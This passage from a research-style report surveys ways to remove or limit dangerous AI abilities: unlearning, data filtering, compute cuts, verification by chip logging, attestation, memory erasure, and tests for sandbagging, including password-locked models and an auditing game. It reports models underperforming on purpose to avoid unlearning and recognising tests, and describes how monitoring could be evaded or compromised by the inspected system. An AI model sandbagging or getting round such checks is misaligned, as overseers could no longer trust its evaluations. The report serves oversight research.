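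The developer then repairs the damaged model by distillation from the undamaged one. If α is 0, nothing changes, and if α and β are both 1, the damaged model starts from random weights. With larger values of α, the forgetting was more durable but the repair took more computing power. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60–80% of the computing power. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the data, whereas perfect filtering requires labels for all of it.

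These results come from models with about 100 million weights and attacks of up to 500 steps. Lee and colleagues also applied UNDO to a Gemma model with 2 billion weights and tested it on WMDP. UNDO also made relearning harder in that model, but the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model too briefly, since they used only 0.015% as much text as in its original training data.

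### Leaving the material out

A developer can avoid the problem of hidden knowledge by filtering the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without texts related to biological threats.

Reading hundreds of millions of documents closely would take too much computing power, so the researchers filtered them in two stages. A simple program searched every document for words from a list and passed more than 90% of them without further checks. A small language model then examined the documents that contained at least two listed words. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. In the stricter version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every document that the word search had flagged, about 8% of the main training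 data.

The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered model on the biological questions and about as well on everything else. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them. The filtering held up for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the best earlier safeguards had withstood. Those safeguards included *circuit breaking*, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous texts. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles undid circuit breaking, but it did not give the filtered models any of the missing biological knowledge.

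This attack was still modest. It took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips and used one token for every 1,800 in the original training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone able to run 100 steps could easily run thousands. They expect an attacker's main difficulty to be finding good material, and note that the WMDP data and test together cost over $200,000 to produce. A state laboratory or a specialist who already has such material would not have that difficulty.

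Filtering also fails if the missing information is in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions and gave the models a passage containing each answer. The filtered models did well because they could still read a text and use it. Adding circuit breaking made them worse at using such passages, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and supplied information. An agent that can search the web could find published facts itself. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could find the same facts without the agent, so filtering still keeps the model from offering information that is hard to find.

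O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false biology to the training data, hoping that a misinformed model would be harder to retrain than an ignorant one. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering, and fine-tuning on the false texts often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology test, possibly because even false texts taught the models enough of the subject's vocabulary to guess better. On the original WMDP biology test, always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46%, so the researchers had to remove many questions that a model could guess.

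### Filtering single words

A document about farming may contain two sentences about disease. A filter that works on whole documents has to keep those sentences or discard the whole document. Models can learn from such fragments. OpenAI trained its early model GPT-2 on English documents, but it learned some French from phrases quoted in them.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens in the training data. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject. In one version, the medical tokens stayed in the model's input, but it was not trained to predict them. In a stricter version, a placeholder replaced them.

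With the stricter version, their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. For document filtering, the figure was about one thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two medical exams, and one of its answers described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. It became slightly worse at biology but not measurably worse at more distant subjects.

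Rathi and Radford needed 13 times as many tokens to restore the missing medical knowledge by fine-tuning as they did for a model unlearned with RMU. For document filtering, they needed only 1.5 times as many. Larger models needed less retraining than smaller ones, as a share of their original training, with every method, and the decline with size was steeper for RMU.

The token-filtered model was also easier to control. After being trained to refuse medical questions, it refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. This matters to a company that wants its model to decline a dangerous request instead of making up an answer.

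All filters depend on labels, and some labels are wrong. *Gradient routing*, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, is meant to make these mistakes less harmful. During training, the developer directs what the model learns from labelled material into a chosen part of the weights, and can later delete that part. Shilov and colleagues developed a version called SGTM in 2025. According to Rathi and Radford, such methods use the model's own internal representations, so in principle related but unlabelled material may end up in the same part of the weights.

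### Training against the skill from the start

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with unlearning. They removed the documents with the most medical content, which made up 20% of the training data by length, and used some of them as a forget set while the model was still training on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that raised the model's error on medical text. They then counted how many tokens of medical research papers each model needed to train on to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

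For models with about 1 billion weights, document filtering alone lasted for 100,000 tokens, document filtering followed by RMU for 150,000, and token filtering alone for 230,000. DETER lasted for 2.09 million, about 20 times as long as document filtering alone. This advantage grew with model size, from three times at 113 million weights, but Glarou and Jaggi used a gentler setting for the largest model and trained each model only once.

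The model treated with RMU needed only about one fourteenth as much retraining to recover as the DETER model, even though it did worse on medical questions beforehand. Scores taken before retraining would therefore have ranked the two methods wrongly. Glarou and Jaggi saw the same pattern when they changed DETER so that its learning and forgetting steps shared a running record of recent weight changes. The model's medical error rose enormously, but almost all of the increase disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning.

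Even DETER's 2.09 million tokens are only about 0.01% of the model's original training. Filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood 300 million tokens, but the two experiments measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi tested when a model could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one, which depends partly on picking up the papers' vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer questions about particular facts, which is probably harder to learn. They also used larger models and different texts for the attack. Neither number is a general estimate of how long filtering lasts.

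The small numbers also suggest a limit of removal itself. A filtered model that learns medicine during fine-tuning may be learning it for the first time, which would mean the ability was gone, as defined at the start. But a model with good general training can learn a new subject quickly, so removal gives little protection against someone who has suitable material and a few chips.

### The methods compared

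The figures below come from different models and tests, so they show roughly how the methods differ and do not rank them exactly.

| Method | What the developer changes | How cheaply the ability returned | What the model lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary unlearning | The finished weights | After retraining on a tenth of the facts, accuracy on the others rose from 0% to 18–68% (Yang and colleagues) | Accuracy on facts to keep fell from 89% to 58–82% |
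| CIR | The finished weights, but only what is specific to each fact | Retraining on related facts restored little biology and somewhat more about hacking (Sondej and Yang) | About 0.1% more error on ordinary text |
| Unlearning, then distillation | All the weights, in a new model | In some 500-step tests, about as slowly as in a model that never had it (Lee and colleagues) | The computing power to train a new model |
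| Document filtering | The training data | Little return after 300 million tokens (O'Brien and colleagues), but 100,000 were enough on another measure (Glarou and Jaggi) | About 8% of documents in one case, with no measured loss in other subjects |
| Token filtering | Single words in the training data | 13 times as many tokens as after RMU (Rathi and Radford), or 230,000 tokens (Glarou and Jaggi) | A little ability in the neighbouring subject |
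| DETER | The training data and the training steps | 2.09 million tokens (Glarou and Jaggi) | Some ability in the neighbouring subject |

In Rathi and Radford's experiment, the benefit of filtering tokens lasted almost nine times as long as that of filtering documents. In Glarou and Jaggi's, it lasted a little over twice as long. Rathi and Radford used a larger model, and the two groups removed different shares of the data.

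A developer with a finished model can use only the first three methods. The others have to begin before training, when developers may not yet know which ability will be dangerous.

### From knowledge to the skill of copying

Most of these experiments try to remove knowledge, which is unusually well suited to removal. A specialised fact appears in few documents, and a model can usually do other tasks without it. O'Brien and colleagues think this is why filtering works. Filtering has worked less well for tendencies such as writing abusive text. When other researchers filtered abusive and harmful material from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. Filtering out stories about machines that copy themselves might therefore do little to remove a model's inclination to copy itself.

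CIR is similarly limited because it treats whatever is common to many texts as irrelevant to what is being removed. Sondej and Yang say this assumption would not hold for a tendency like seeking power. Their test questions also came from a set that excluded questions about skills.

Lee and colleagues tried to remove Korean and two arithmetic operations from models. Sondej and colleagues tried to make small models forget how to write Python programs while keeping their ability to predict Wikipedia articles. After retraining, models treated with their method, MUDMAN, had a higher error on Python code than models treated with TAR. The Python experiment is the closest of these to self-replication, since programming is a general computing skill, but its largest model had only 1 billion weights. It tested how well the models predicted code, but not whether they could write working programs or had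 kept other computing skills. Anthropic tried to reduce the hacking skill of Opus 4.7, a commercial model.

Copying a model is harder to separate from ordinary system administration than Python is from encyclopedia articles, or Korean from English. None of the experiments tried to remove the skill of self-replication, so what follows is inferred from their results. The forget set for copying would largely match the retain set of any model that has to maintain servers. MUDMAN would block most of the changes, because nearly every weight that helps with copying also helps with permitted work. Ordinary unlearning would damage the shared skills, and the first customer to fine-tune the model for server maintenance might unintentionally restore them.

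Filtering would face the same overlap. Filtering out one subject also tends to weaken a model in related subjects, the closest one most of all, as happened with biology when researchers removed medicine. The skills closest to copying are the ones customers pay for. A developer could filter out only the few documents that discuss self-replicating AI, but a model that had never read them could still follow an installation manual in its prompt, just as the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could use a passage about biology.

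## What less processing power does, and how a cut could be checked

Unlearning and data filtering change what a model has learned. Cutting its computing power can leave that unchanged and still limit what the model does, because it then works more slowly or in fewer copies. Inspectors also have something physical to examine, since chips take up space, draw power and carry serial numbers.

### Fewer chips

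Suppose the company with the hacking-capable system owns 1,000 chips, and each copy of the system needs eight. The company can run 125 copies at once. A tenfold cut leaves 100 chips, enough for 12 copies with the same weights and skills.

How much safer this cut makes a system depends on how closely the harm is tied to the amount of work the system does. A system that sends fraudulent messages would send about a tenth as many, but one that looks for a serious flaw in a program may need to succeed only once. If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance, 1,000 attempts in a day have a 63% chance of finding the flaw, and 100 attempts have a 9.5% chance. At the lower rate, the chance reaches 63% after ten days, a delay of nine days. Programmers may repair the flaw in that time, and a person who reviews the system's actions has ten times as long for each one.

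When too few chips remain to hold all the weights in fast memory, the model becomes extremely slow, as it did on Anthropic's TV boxes, but it can still reach the same answers.

### Smaller models and shorter reasoning

A smaller model gives worse answers on average, however long it runs. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, has scored three sizes of two generations of OpenAI's models:

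| Generation | Full size | Mini | Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 150.0 | 145.6 | 141.0 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 156.1 | 148.7 | 146.2 |

The margins of error are wide, from 153.4 to 164.0 for GPT-5.4 and from 145.7 to 155.9 for its mini version. Even so, the mini model of March 2026 scored almost as high as the full model of the previous August, and the nano model scored slightly higher than the August mini. Seven months of development roughly made up for one step down in size. An average score also may not reflect a particular skill. For example, Palisade's smaller Qwen model was better at copying itself than a larger, older one.

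The index gives each model one score for all its reasoning settings, so it does not directly show how much a cap on reasoning would lower a model's score. OpenAI's Pro versions, which use more computing power on each answer, offer a rough comparison. They scored between 0.5 and 1.6 points higher than the standard versions of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. These gaps are much smaller than the 7.4 points between GPT-5.4 and its mini version, but they only show the effect of more reasoning on models that already reason at length.

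Taking away reasoning altogether probably costs more. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale, using 1,324 results from 38 standard tests. They assumed that a model with ability *C* gets this score on a test of difficulty *D*:

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%, and α is how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. On this scale, GPT-4o, which answers without reasoning first, reached 1.77. OpenAI's reasoning model o1, released later the same year, reached 2.28 at high effort. The best models improve by about 0.55 a year, so the difference of 0.51 equals about eleven months of progress.

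Ho and colleagues also related their scale to the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long people need for them. By their formula, a drop of 0.51 makes those tasks about 6.6 times shorter. But some of the difference between the two models comes from o1's extra training, so capping o1's reasoning would not necessarily reduce it to GPT-4o's level.

### How the ability comes back

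Repeated attempts can make up for lower quality if there is a way to tell which attempt succeeded. A weakened model that solves a problem 10% of the time has a 90% chance of solving it at least once in 22 independent tries. Repetition helps an agent break into a computer because the agent can see whether it got in. It helps much less with writing a sound medical study, because nobody can quickly pick out the one good attempt.

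A better harness makes a model more capable without any change to its weights. In Anthropic's experiments, the notes that copies left for one another had this effect on a small model. A company that tests its downgraded system with one harness and sells it with another has therefore not tested the system it sells.

A system can also get around a limit on its operator's chips by using hardware the operator doesn't control. A system with money and a network connection can rent chips, and a reduced model can send the hard part of a task to a stronger model run by another company.

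Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computing power, and researchers have measured this effect across the field.

### How fast better methods offset a cut

Ho and colleagues described ability as a function of the computing power *F* that a developer spends on training:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

Here *k* is the gain from more computing power, and *b* is the quality of the methods. The estimate of *k*, 0.168, comes from three families of Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes. By this formula, a tenfold cut in the computing power used in training lowers *C* by 0.168 × ln 10, or about 0.39. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so at that rate better methods would make up the loss in about 1.3 years.

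The same numbers give the yearly fall in the power needed for a fixed ability, which is e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold. In general, if the requirement falls by a factor *g* each year, a cut by a factor *c* lasts

*t* = ln *c* / ln *g* years.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reports higher rates. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Its analysis tracks the models that reached each level of ability with the least training power so far. The training power needed to reach a given level fell by a median of 16-fold a year across levels, and by 60-fold a year in an average weighted by the analyst's own judgement. The post contrasts this with the standard figure of about threefold a year, from earlier work by Ho and others on 2012 to 2023, which covered only the first and largest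 stage of training.

| Yearly fall in the power needed | Basis | Tenfold cut offset in | Hundredfold cut offset in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Models of 2012–2023, first stage of training | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 9-fold | Ho and colleagues, models with the best methods | 1.0 year | 2.1 years |
| 16-fold | MIRI, median | 10 months | 1.7 years |
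| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted average | 7 months | 1.1 years |

None of these rates is well established. The sixfold estimate ranges from no fall to 50-fold, mainly because *k* differs between the Llama families. MIRI's analyst expected a fall of about 20-fold in the following year, with an 80% chance that it would be between 2-fold and 200-fold. The highest rates may be inflated, since newer models reason longer when they answer and so need less training for the same score. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change an estimate almost tenfold, and suggests that much of the progress may come from better training data instead of cleverer methods.

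The rates describe the whole field of AI. They apply to a particular machine only if someone, or the machine itself, retrains or redesigns it. A model with fixed weights on a fixed set of chips gains nothing when a laboratory elsewhere finds a better training method. The figures also concern the processing power used for training, so they are little help in predicting the effect of cutting the number of chips that run a finished model.

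Even a redesigned machine may catch up more slowly if the limit on its processing power is very low. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, some improvements help only in large training runs. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cuts the computing power needed for large runs by a factor of 10 to 50, while some other innovations help little or even do harm in small ones. Ho and colleagues caution that the rate of improvement may differ between small and large runs, and that they had too little data to check.

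### What other people can already download

Downgrading one machine does not weaken the machines other people own. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January, a gap of about 8 points on its index. Replacing GPT-5.4 with its mini version would have meant a similar drop. The mini model scored 148.7, barely above the 148.2 of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that anyone had been able to download since January.

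The lag is longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for hacking and related skills in October 2026. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compares results on private and public tests and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that held for the four-month figure, the true lag would be closer to eight months.

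Downgrading one closed model protects against criminals for less than a year unless developers of open-weight models also hold back. The owner may worry instead that its own machine will act against it from inside the company's network. Open-weight models elsewhere do not increase that danger, so the downgrade remains useful against it.

### Counting and metering chips

A regulator, a customer or a rival government may not take the owner's word for a cut. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a way of checking rules on the training of large models, and later proposals build on it. It relies on a *hash*, a short string that a computer calculates from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same one. The check has four steps:

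1. At random moments, a chip's *firmware*, its built-in control software, copies the weights in the chip's memory and stores their hash. The moments have to be random because the operator could otherwise load false weights just before each copy.
2. The operator keeps a record of every training run, with its data, settings and intermediate weights.
3. An inspector picks chips at random, reads their hashes and asks for the matching records. Retraining short stretches then shows whether the records are genuine.
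4. Governments track chips from the factory onwards, so that the inspector knows how many there are to choose from.

Suppose an operator with 1,000 chips secretly uses ten of them for a year, which was enough to train GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020. If each chip saves a hash once every ten days on average, about 95% of the ten will have saved one within a month, so a randomly chosen chip has about a 0.95% chance of being incriminating. To have a 90% chance of catching the operator, the inspector must check *s* chips, where (1 − 0.0095)^*s* = 0.1. Shavit gives 243 inspections a year. Larger violations can be caught with fewer inspections. He estimated that about 232 inspectors could monitor ten million chips worldwide for training runs some thirty times the size of GPT-3's. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors at the time.

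The method is much worse at detecting that someone has quietly reversed a downgrade, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. If eight chips among ten million are running the original model, an inspector would have to examine about 2.5 million to have a 90% chance of finding at least one of them.

Inspectors can also check the total number of chips and total power use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that inspectors could immediately begin counting the chips in a data centre and installing cameras to make sure that none leave. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the policy institute RAND, suggests sensors that record power use. Inspectors could then check whether the declared work accounts for the power. If a company claims to have switched off nine tenths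 of its chips but the building draws as much electricity as before, the company would have to explain why.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) examines whether puzzles that take up the time or memory of a graphics processing unit (GPU), the usual AI chip, leave measurable traces of how heavily the chip is in use. If they do, an inspector would have another kind of meter and would not have to trust the chip's own security features, which the paper describes as insufficient against an opponent with large resources.

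Even a correct total of computing power doesn't show which model is running. One hundred chips can run the original system or its weakened successor, and they use about the same amount of electricity either way. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues similarly that, under a treaty, totals of computing power alone would not be enough to rule out secret development.

### Hardware that reports what it runs

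Some chips can report what software they are running, a process called *attestation*. The manufacturer places a secret key inside the chip. When a program starts, the hardware computes a hash of it and signs the hash with the key. The inspector then compares the signed hash with the hash of the approved program. If the hash includes the weight file, the report also identifies the model. A reasoning cap can be part of the approved program, and because the cap is only a setting, there is hardly any other way to check it.

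Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* describes the usual arrangement, a *trusted execution environment*, which is a sealed part of the machine whose memory even the operating system cannot read. It issues a signed document to prove that the expected code is running. Such features exist today but are scattered. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* proposes extending them to a whole data centre and adding tamper-evident cameras that outsiders can watch.

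But the operator keeps the chips in its own building, and Shavit noted that someone with unlimited physical access can defeat these mechanisms. He expected most such attacks to damage the chip visibly, so inspectors would still have to examine a sample of chips. Many chips already sold lack the necessary features. Baker and colleagues found plausible answers to every technical difficulty they identified, but concluded that an operator will probably be able to get round both built-in features and external sensors until engineers have done much more work on them.

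### Testing which model is answering

An inspector who cannot rely on the hardware can study the model's answers. A *statistical identity test* compares the model a company serves with a reference copy of the one it claims to serve. A model's answers are partly random, so the inspector sends the same prompts to both many times and compares how often each answer occurs.

Suppose the claimed model answers "yes" to a question 60% of the time, and a substitute does so 50% of the time. With about 210 answers, the inspector can detect the substitute 90% of the time, with a 5% risk of accusing an honest operator. If the two differ by one percentage point, the inspector needs about a hundred times as many answers. Small differences can matter, since merely storing a model's weights at lower precision can restore what it was made to forget. Fine-tuning a model to restore one skill may barely change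 its answers on other subjects, so the prompts need to cover the removed skill.

The operator can cheat by recognising the inspector's prompts and sending only those to the approved model. Checking ordinary traffic afterwards avoids this. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes putting devices on every wire between a data centre and the outside world to hash everything that passes. An auditor can later demand the original data for any hash, and the operator cannot substitute other data. In MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, the inspector reruns random samples from such records in an isolated facility, where neither side's secrets can leak.

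Recomputing a sample of answers easily catches frequent cheating. If the operator uses the forbidden model for one request in 100, a sample of 300 requests has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If the operator uses it for one in a million, the sample has to be about three million to have the same chance, and a single forbidden answer may be enough to do the harm. Different chips also round numbers slightly differently, so the recomputed answer may not match exactly even when the operator is honest.

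A cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a particular answer would make sampling unnecessary. But according to MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, computing such proofs slows a model by several orders of magnitude, which makes the proofs impractical for ordinary use.

### Proving that a device is empty

After a downgrade, the original weights may still be on the company's machines. Deleting a file proves nothing to an outsider, who cannot see whether another copy is on the same disk. A *proof of secure erasure* answers this by filling the device's memory completely. In the simplest version from Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, the inspector proceeds as follows:

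1. Send the device as many random bits as its memory can hold, and have the device store them.
2. Ask for one randomly chosen block of this data, and time the reply.
3. Repeat the question many times with other blocks, and accept only if every reply is right and arrives in time.

Random data cannot be compressed, so a device that still holds the old weights must have discarded an equal amount of that data. If a fraction *m* of the data is missing, the device passes *r* questions about it with a probability of about (1 − *m*)^*r*. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 35 gigabytes when stored at a quarter of the usual precision, or 5.5% of the memory of a 640-gigabyte server. A server that kept those weights would have a 32% chance of passing 20 questions and a 0.4% chance of passing 100.

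The inspector can verify erasure without knowing what was on the device before. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) contrasts erasure with memory attestation, which checks the contents against an expected state. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) points out that a device's new owner also learns that no malicious software remains on it. Erasure would thus remove the old model and any conventional program it had left behind.

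The proof fails if a second machine can store the random data and send the device the answers. Older versions required the inspector to cut off all the device's communications, for instance with a metal enclosure. Bursuc and colleagues proved that a time limit can be enough if the second machine is farther from the device than the inspector is. A signal needs at least 100 microseconds to travel to a machine 15 kilometres away and back, so the inspector can set a limit too short for the device to get help from that distance.

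The time limit protects much less well inside a data centre, where the helper might be in the next rack, so the inspector would have to erase all the machines together. In *Memory Wipes*, samdorey outlines a way to do this across a whole cluster, aiming to finish in minutes without trusting the operator's hardware, but concedes that a small part of the memory may be impossible to wipe. Bursuc and colleagues designed and proved their protocols for cheap household and industrial devices, so their results do not show that the method works on thousands of AI servers.

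### Whether the checking tools can be trusted

All these checks depend on software or instruments that somebody made. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed in his lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) why reading a tool's code is not enough to establish that the tool is honest. His example was a compiler, the program that translates other programs:

1. Thompson changes the compiler so that whenever it translates the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password of his own. Anyone who reads the compiler's code can see this change.
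2. He adds a second change. Whenever the compiler translates a new version of *itself*, it inserts both changes again.
3. He translates the altered compiler once, installs the result and removes both changes from the written code.

The written code of both the compiler and the password program is now clean. But the installed compiler still adds the secret password, and it passes both tricks on to every new compiler built with it. The second trick resembles the program that prints itself. Thompson concluded that people cannot fully trust code they did not create, and that the problem gets harder to detect at lower levels, down to the instructions built into a chip.

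An inspector who reads a chip's firmware and finds nothing wrong with its logging program is in the same position. Shavit mentions that the chipmaker and the operator could have worked together to build in a way to switch off the logging, and Baker and colleagues list untrustworthy suppliers among the severe security problems of built-in features. The downgraded machine may itself be a supplier. If it wrote the monitoring software before its downgrade, or maintains the compiler that builds it, the inspector has to trust the system under inspection.

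The usual remedies are to use independent tools and simple devices. An inspector can translate the same code with an unrelated compiler and compare the results, since two unrelated suppliers are unlikely to have hidden the same trick. MIRI's *A system overview* assigns the critical work, computing and comparing hashes, to very small devices that each side can secure by itself, and leaves the heavy computing to machines that nobody has to trust. These methods reduce the number of things that have to be trusted, but they don't remove the need for trust completely.

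### Copies that nobody knows about

Inspecting known machines cannot rule out a copy of the original model elsewhere, and neither can testing the weakened model. Even if an inspector has counted the company's chips, confirmed that they run the weakened model and watched the company erase the original from every server, an employee may have taken a copy home a month earlier.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists proving negative claims among the main difficulties of checking agreements on AI. Although finding one hidden copy would disprove the claim that there are none, proving that claim would require searching every place where a copy could be.

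Research on finding hidden chips suggests how hard checking a cut in processing power would be. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how well the proposed methods would work as the forbidden activity needs fewer chips. Koopmanschap and Barten consider it feasible to monitor known chips and track new ones, and expect the search for hidden ones to fail first. Of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but had located the buildings for only 15%, in a search that covered only large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million chips may remain unaccounted for after further tracing.

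A data centre's size determines whether a satellite can find it. The comparison below uses Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, and assumes that nobody is trying to hide the building.

| Chips (H100 or equivalent) | Power | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large cooling plant, unusual for a building of that size |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled units like those of a hospital or hotel |
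| 100 | 100 kilowatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 8 | About 8 kilowatts | Nothing distinctive |

In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. The last row extends their figures to a single server, which can run a copy of many current models. A stored copy needs no AI chip, since 140 gigabytes fit on a memory stick. The proposals for international agreements are not designed for this scale. Baker and colleagues consider only activities that use thousands of chips for several months, and Shavit says that people could copy a finished model's weights "undetectably" and run it on consumer hardware.

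A developer can narrow the gap by starting to keep records before the model exists. If devices on every wire have recorded all traffic since the first day of training, the records can show whether anything the size of the weights ever left by that route. If the company has also logged every disk that entered or left the building, an auditor can follow each known copy from its creation to its erasure. People could still take copies out in other ways, and to detect those, Baker and colleagues rely on protected whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence services. They consider these methods the closest to being ready, but cannot say how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about the copy and how loyal they are. If a company decides on a downgrade only after its model has turned out to be dangerous, it cannot go back and create the records it would need. For an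 open-weight model, even complete records would not help, because strangers hold copies that the developer has no right or means to inspect.

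## Experiments on telling a missing ability from a hidden one

An inspector who has confirmed which weights are running still has to find out what the model can do. If it completes a task more often than luck would explain, it has the ability. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability, the tester may have chosen a poor prompt or harness, or the model may be sandbagging.

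How much a failure proves depends on the tester's skill at elicitation. Suppose a downgrade had an even chance of removing an ability, and let *q* be the chance that the tester would bring it out if it were still there. After a failed test, the chance that the ability survived is

(1 − *q*) / (2 − *q*)

If *q* is 80%, this is about 17%. If *q* is only 10%, because the model sandbags well, it is about 47%, just below the 50% before the test. To estimate *q*, researchers use models in which they have hidden an ability themselves.

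### Models with a hidden ability

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to give a weak model's answers to ordinary prompts and a strong model's answers to prompts containing a password, usually "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" They also trained the models to give weak answers to prompts containing wrong passwords, such as "My car is in the shop". Because the models answer well with the correct password, researchers know the ability is there and can check whether an elicitation method brings it out without the password. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) report in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that fine-tuning on a few good answers was effective at bringing it out.

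A password-locked model does badly because researchers trained it to. In 2024, Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, looked for sandbagging in models that had not been trained to do it. When it told models that a high score on an arithmetic test would trigger unlearning, they scored lower. This matters for capability downgrades because a developer who uses test results to decide which abilities to remove gives a model with goals of its own a reason to do badly. But the researchers built the situation to look for sandbagging, so the result does not show how often models sandbag in ordinary testing.

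Sandbagging can also arise without any motive. Taylor and colleagues list shallow unlearning as one possible cause. If a developer only suppresses an ability but believes it is gone, the model scores below what it can do, much like a password-locked one.

### Models that recognise tests

A model can sandbag on tests and work normally elsewhere only if it has some way to tell them apart. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites research in which leading models distinguished records of tests from records of ordinary use much better than chance. Other researchers found the same distinction in the numbers that models compute internally.

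Evaluation awareness can increase during training. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that the rate of stated awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run at OpenAI. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) also describes a large increase after training aimed only at higher capability.

Developers now report such rates in *system cards*, the documents they publish about new models. They typically have a second model read the tested model's written reasoning and count how often it mentions a test, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). This method misses any awareness that the tested model does not write down, so a lower rate in a newer model could mean that it recognises fewer tests or only that it mentions them less often.

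Researchers disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. Knecht and colleagues added remarks about being tested to the reasoning of open-weight models, or removed them, and the answers changed little. Aranguri and Bloom found that such remarks made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more requests on a safety test. In a third experiment, models trained on documents about how safety tests are designed scored better on those tests without ever mentioning them. Most of this research concerns whether models behave more safely when they recognise a test, so it gives little information about whether they hide abilities. One study reviewed in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found models less sensitive to tests of capability than to tests of safety.

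### The auditing game

Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, ran a contest to find out whether testers can catch sandbagging when someone is trying to fool them. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of the same size had to work out which ones were sandbagging and on which tasks. The tasks covered reasoning, programming, hacking puzzles, difficult science questions and noughts and crosses.

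Two of the five models, Cedar and Oak, were sandbaggers. The red team made both by training a Llama model with 70 billion weights to imitate one with 8 billion unless the prompt contained a password. Cedar imitated the smaller model on many tasks, and Oak only on the hacking puzzles. The other three models did not sandbag, though the red team gave two of them odd habits to arouse suspicion.

To win, the blue team had to estimate the chance of sandbagging at 90% or more for both sandbaggers and at 50% or less for every honest model. The team had 160 hours of work before it was allowed to train the models and another 80 hours after.

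| Model | What it was | Blue team's estimate without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking puzzles | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, sometimes switches languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. In its first report, it wrote "we are confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The rules probably pushed the team's estimates towards the extremes, but they do not explain why it was wrong about all three honest models.

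### Why questioning the models failed

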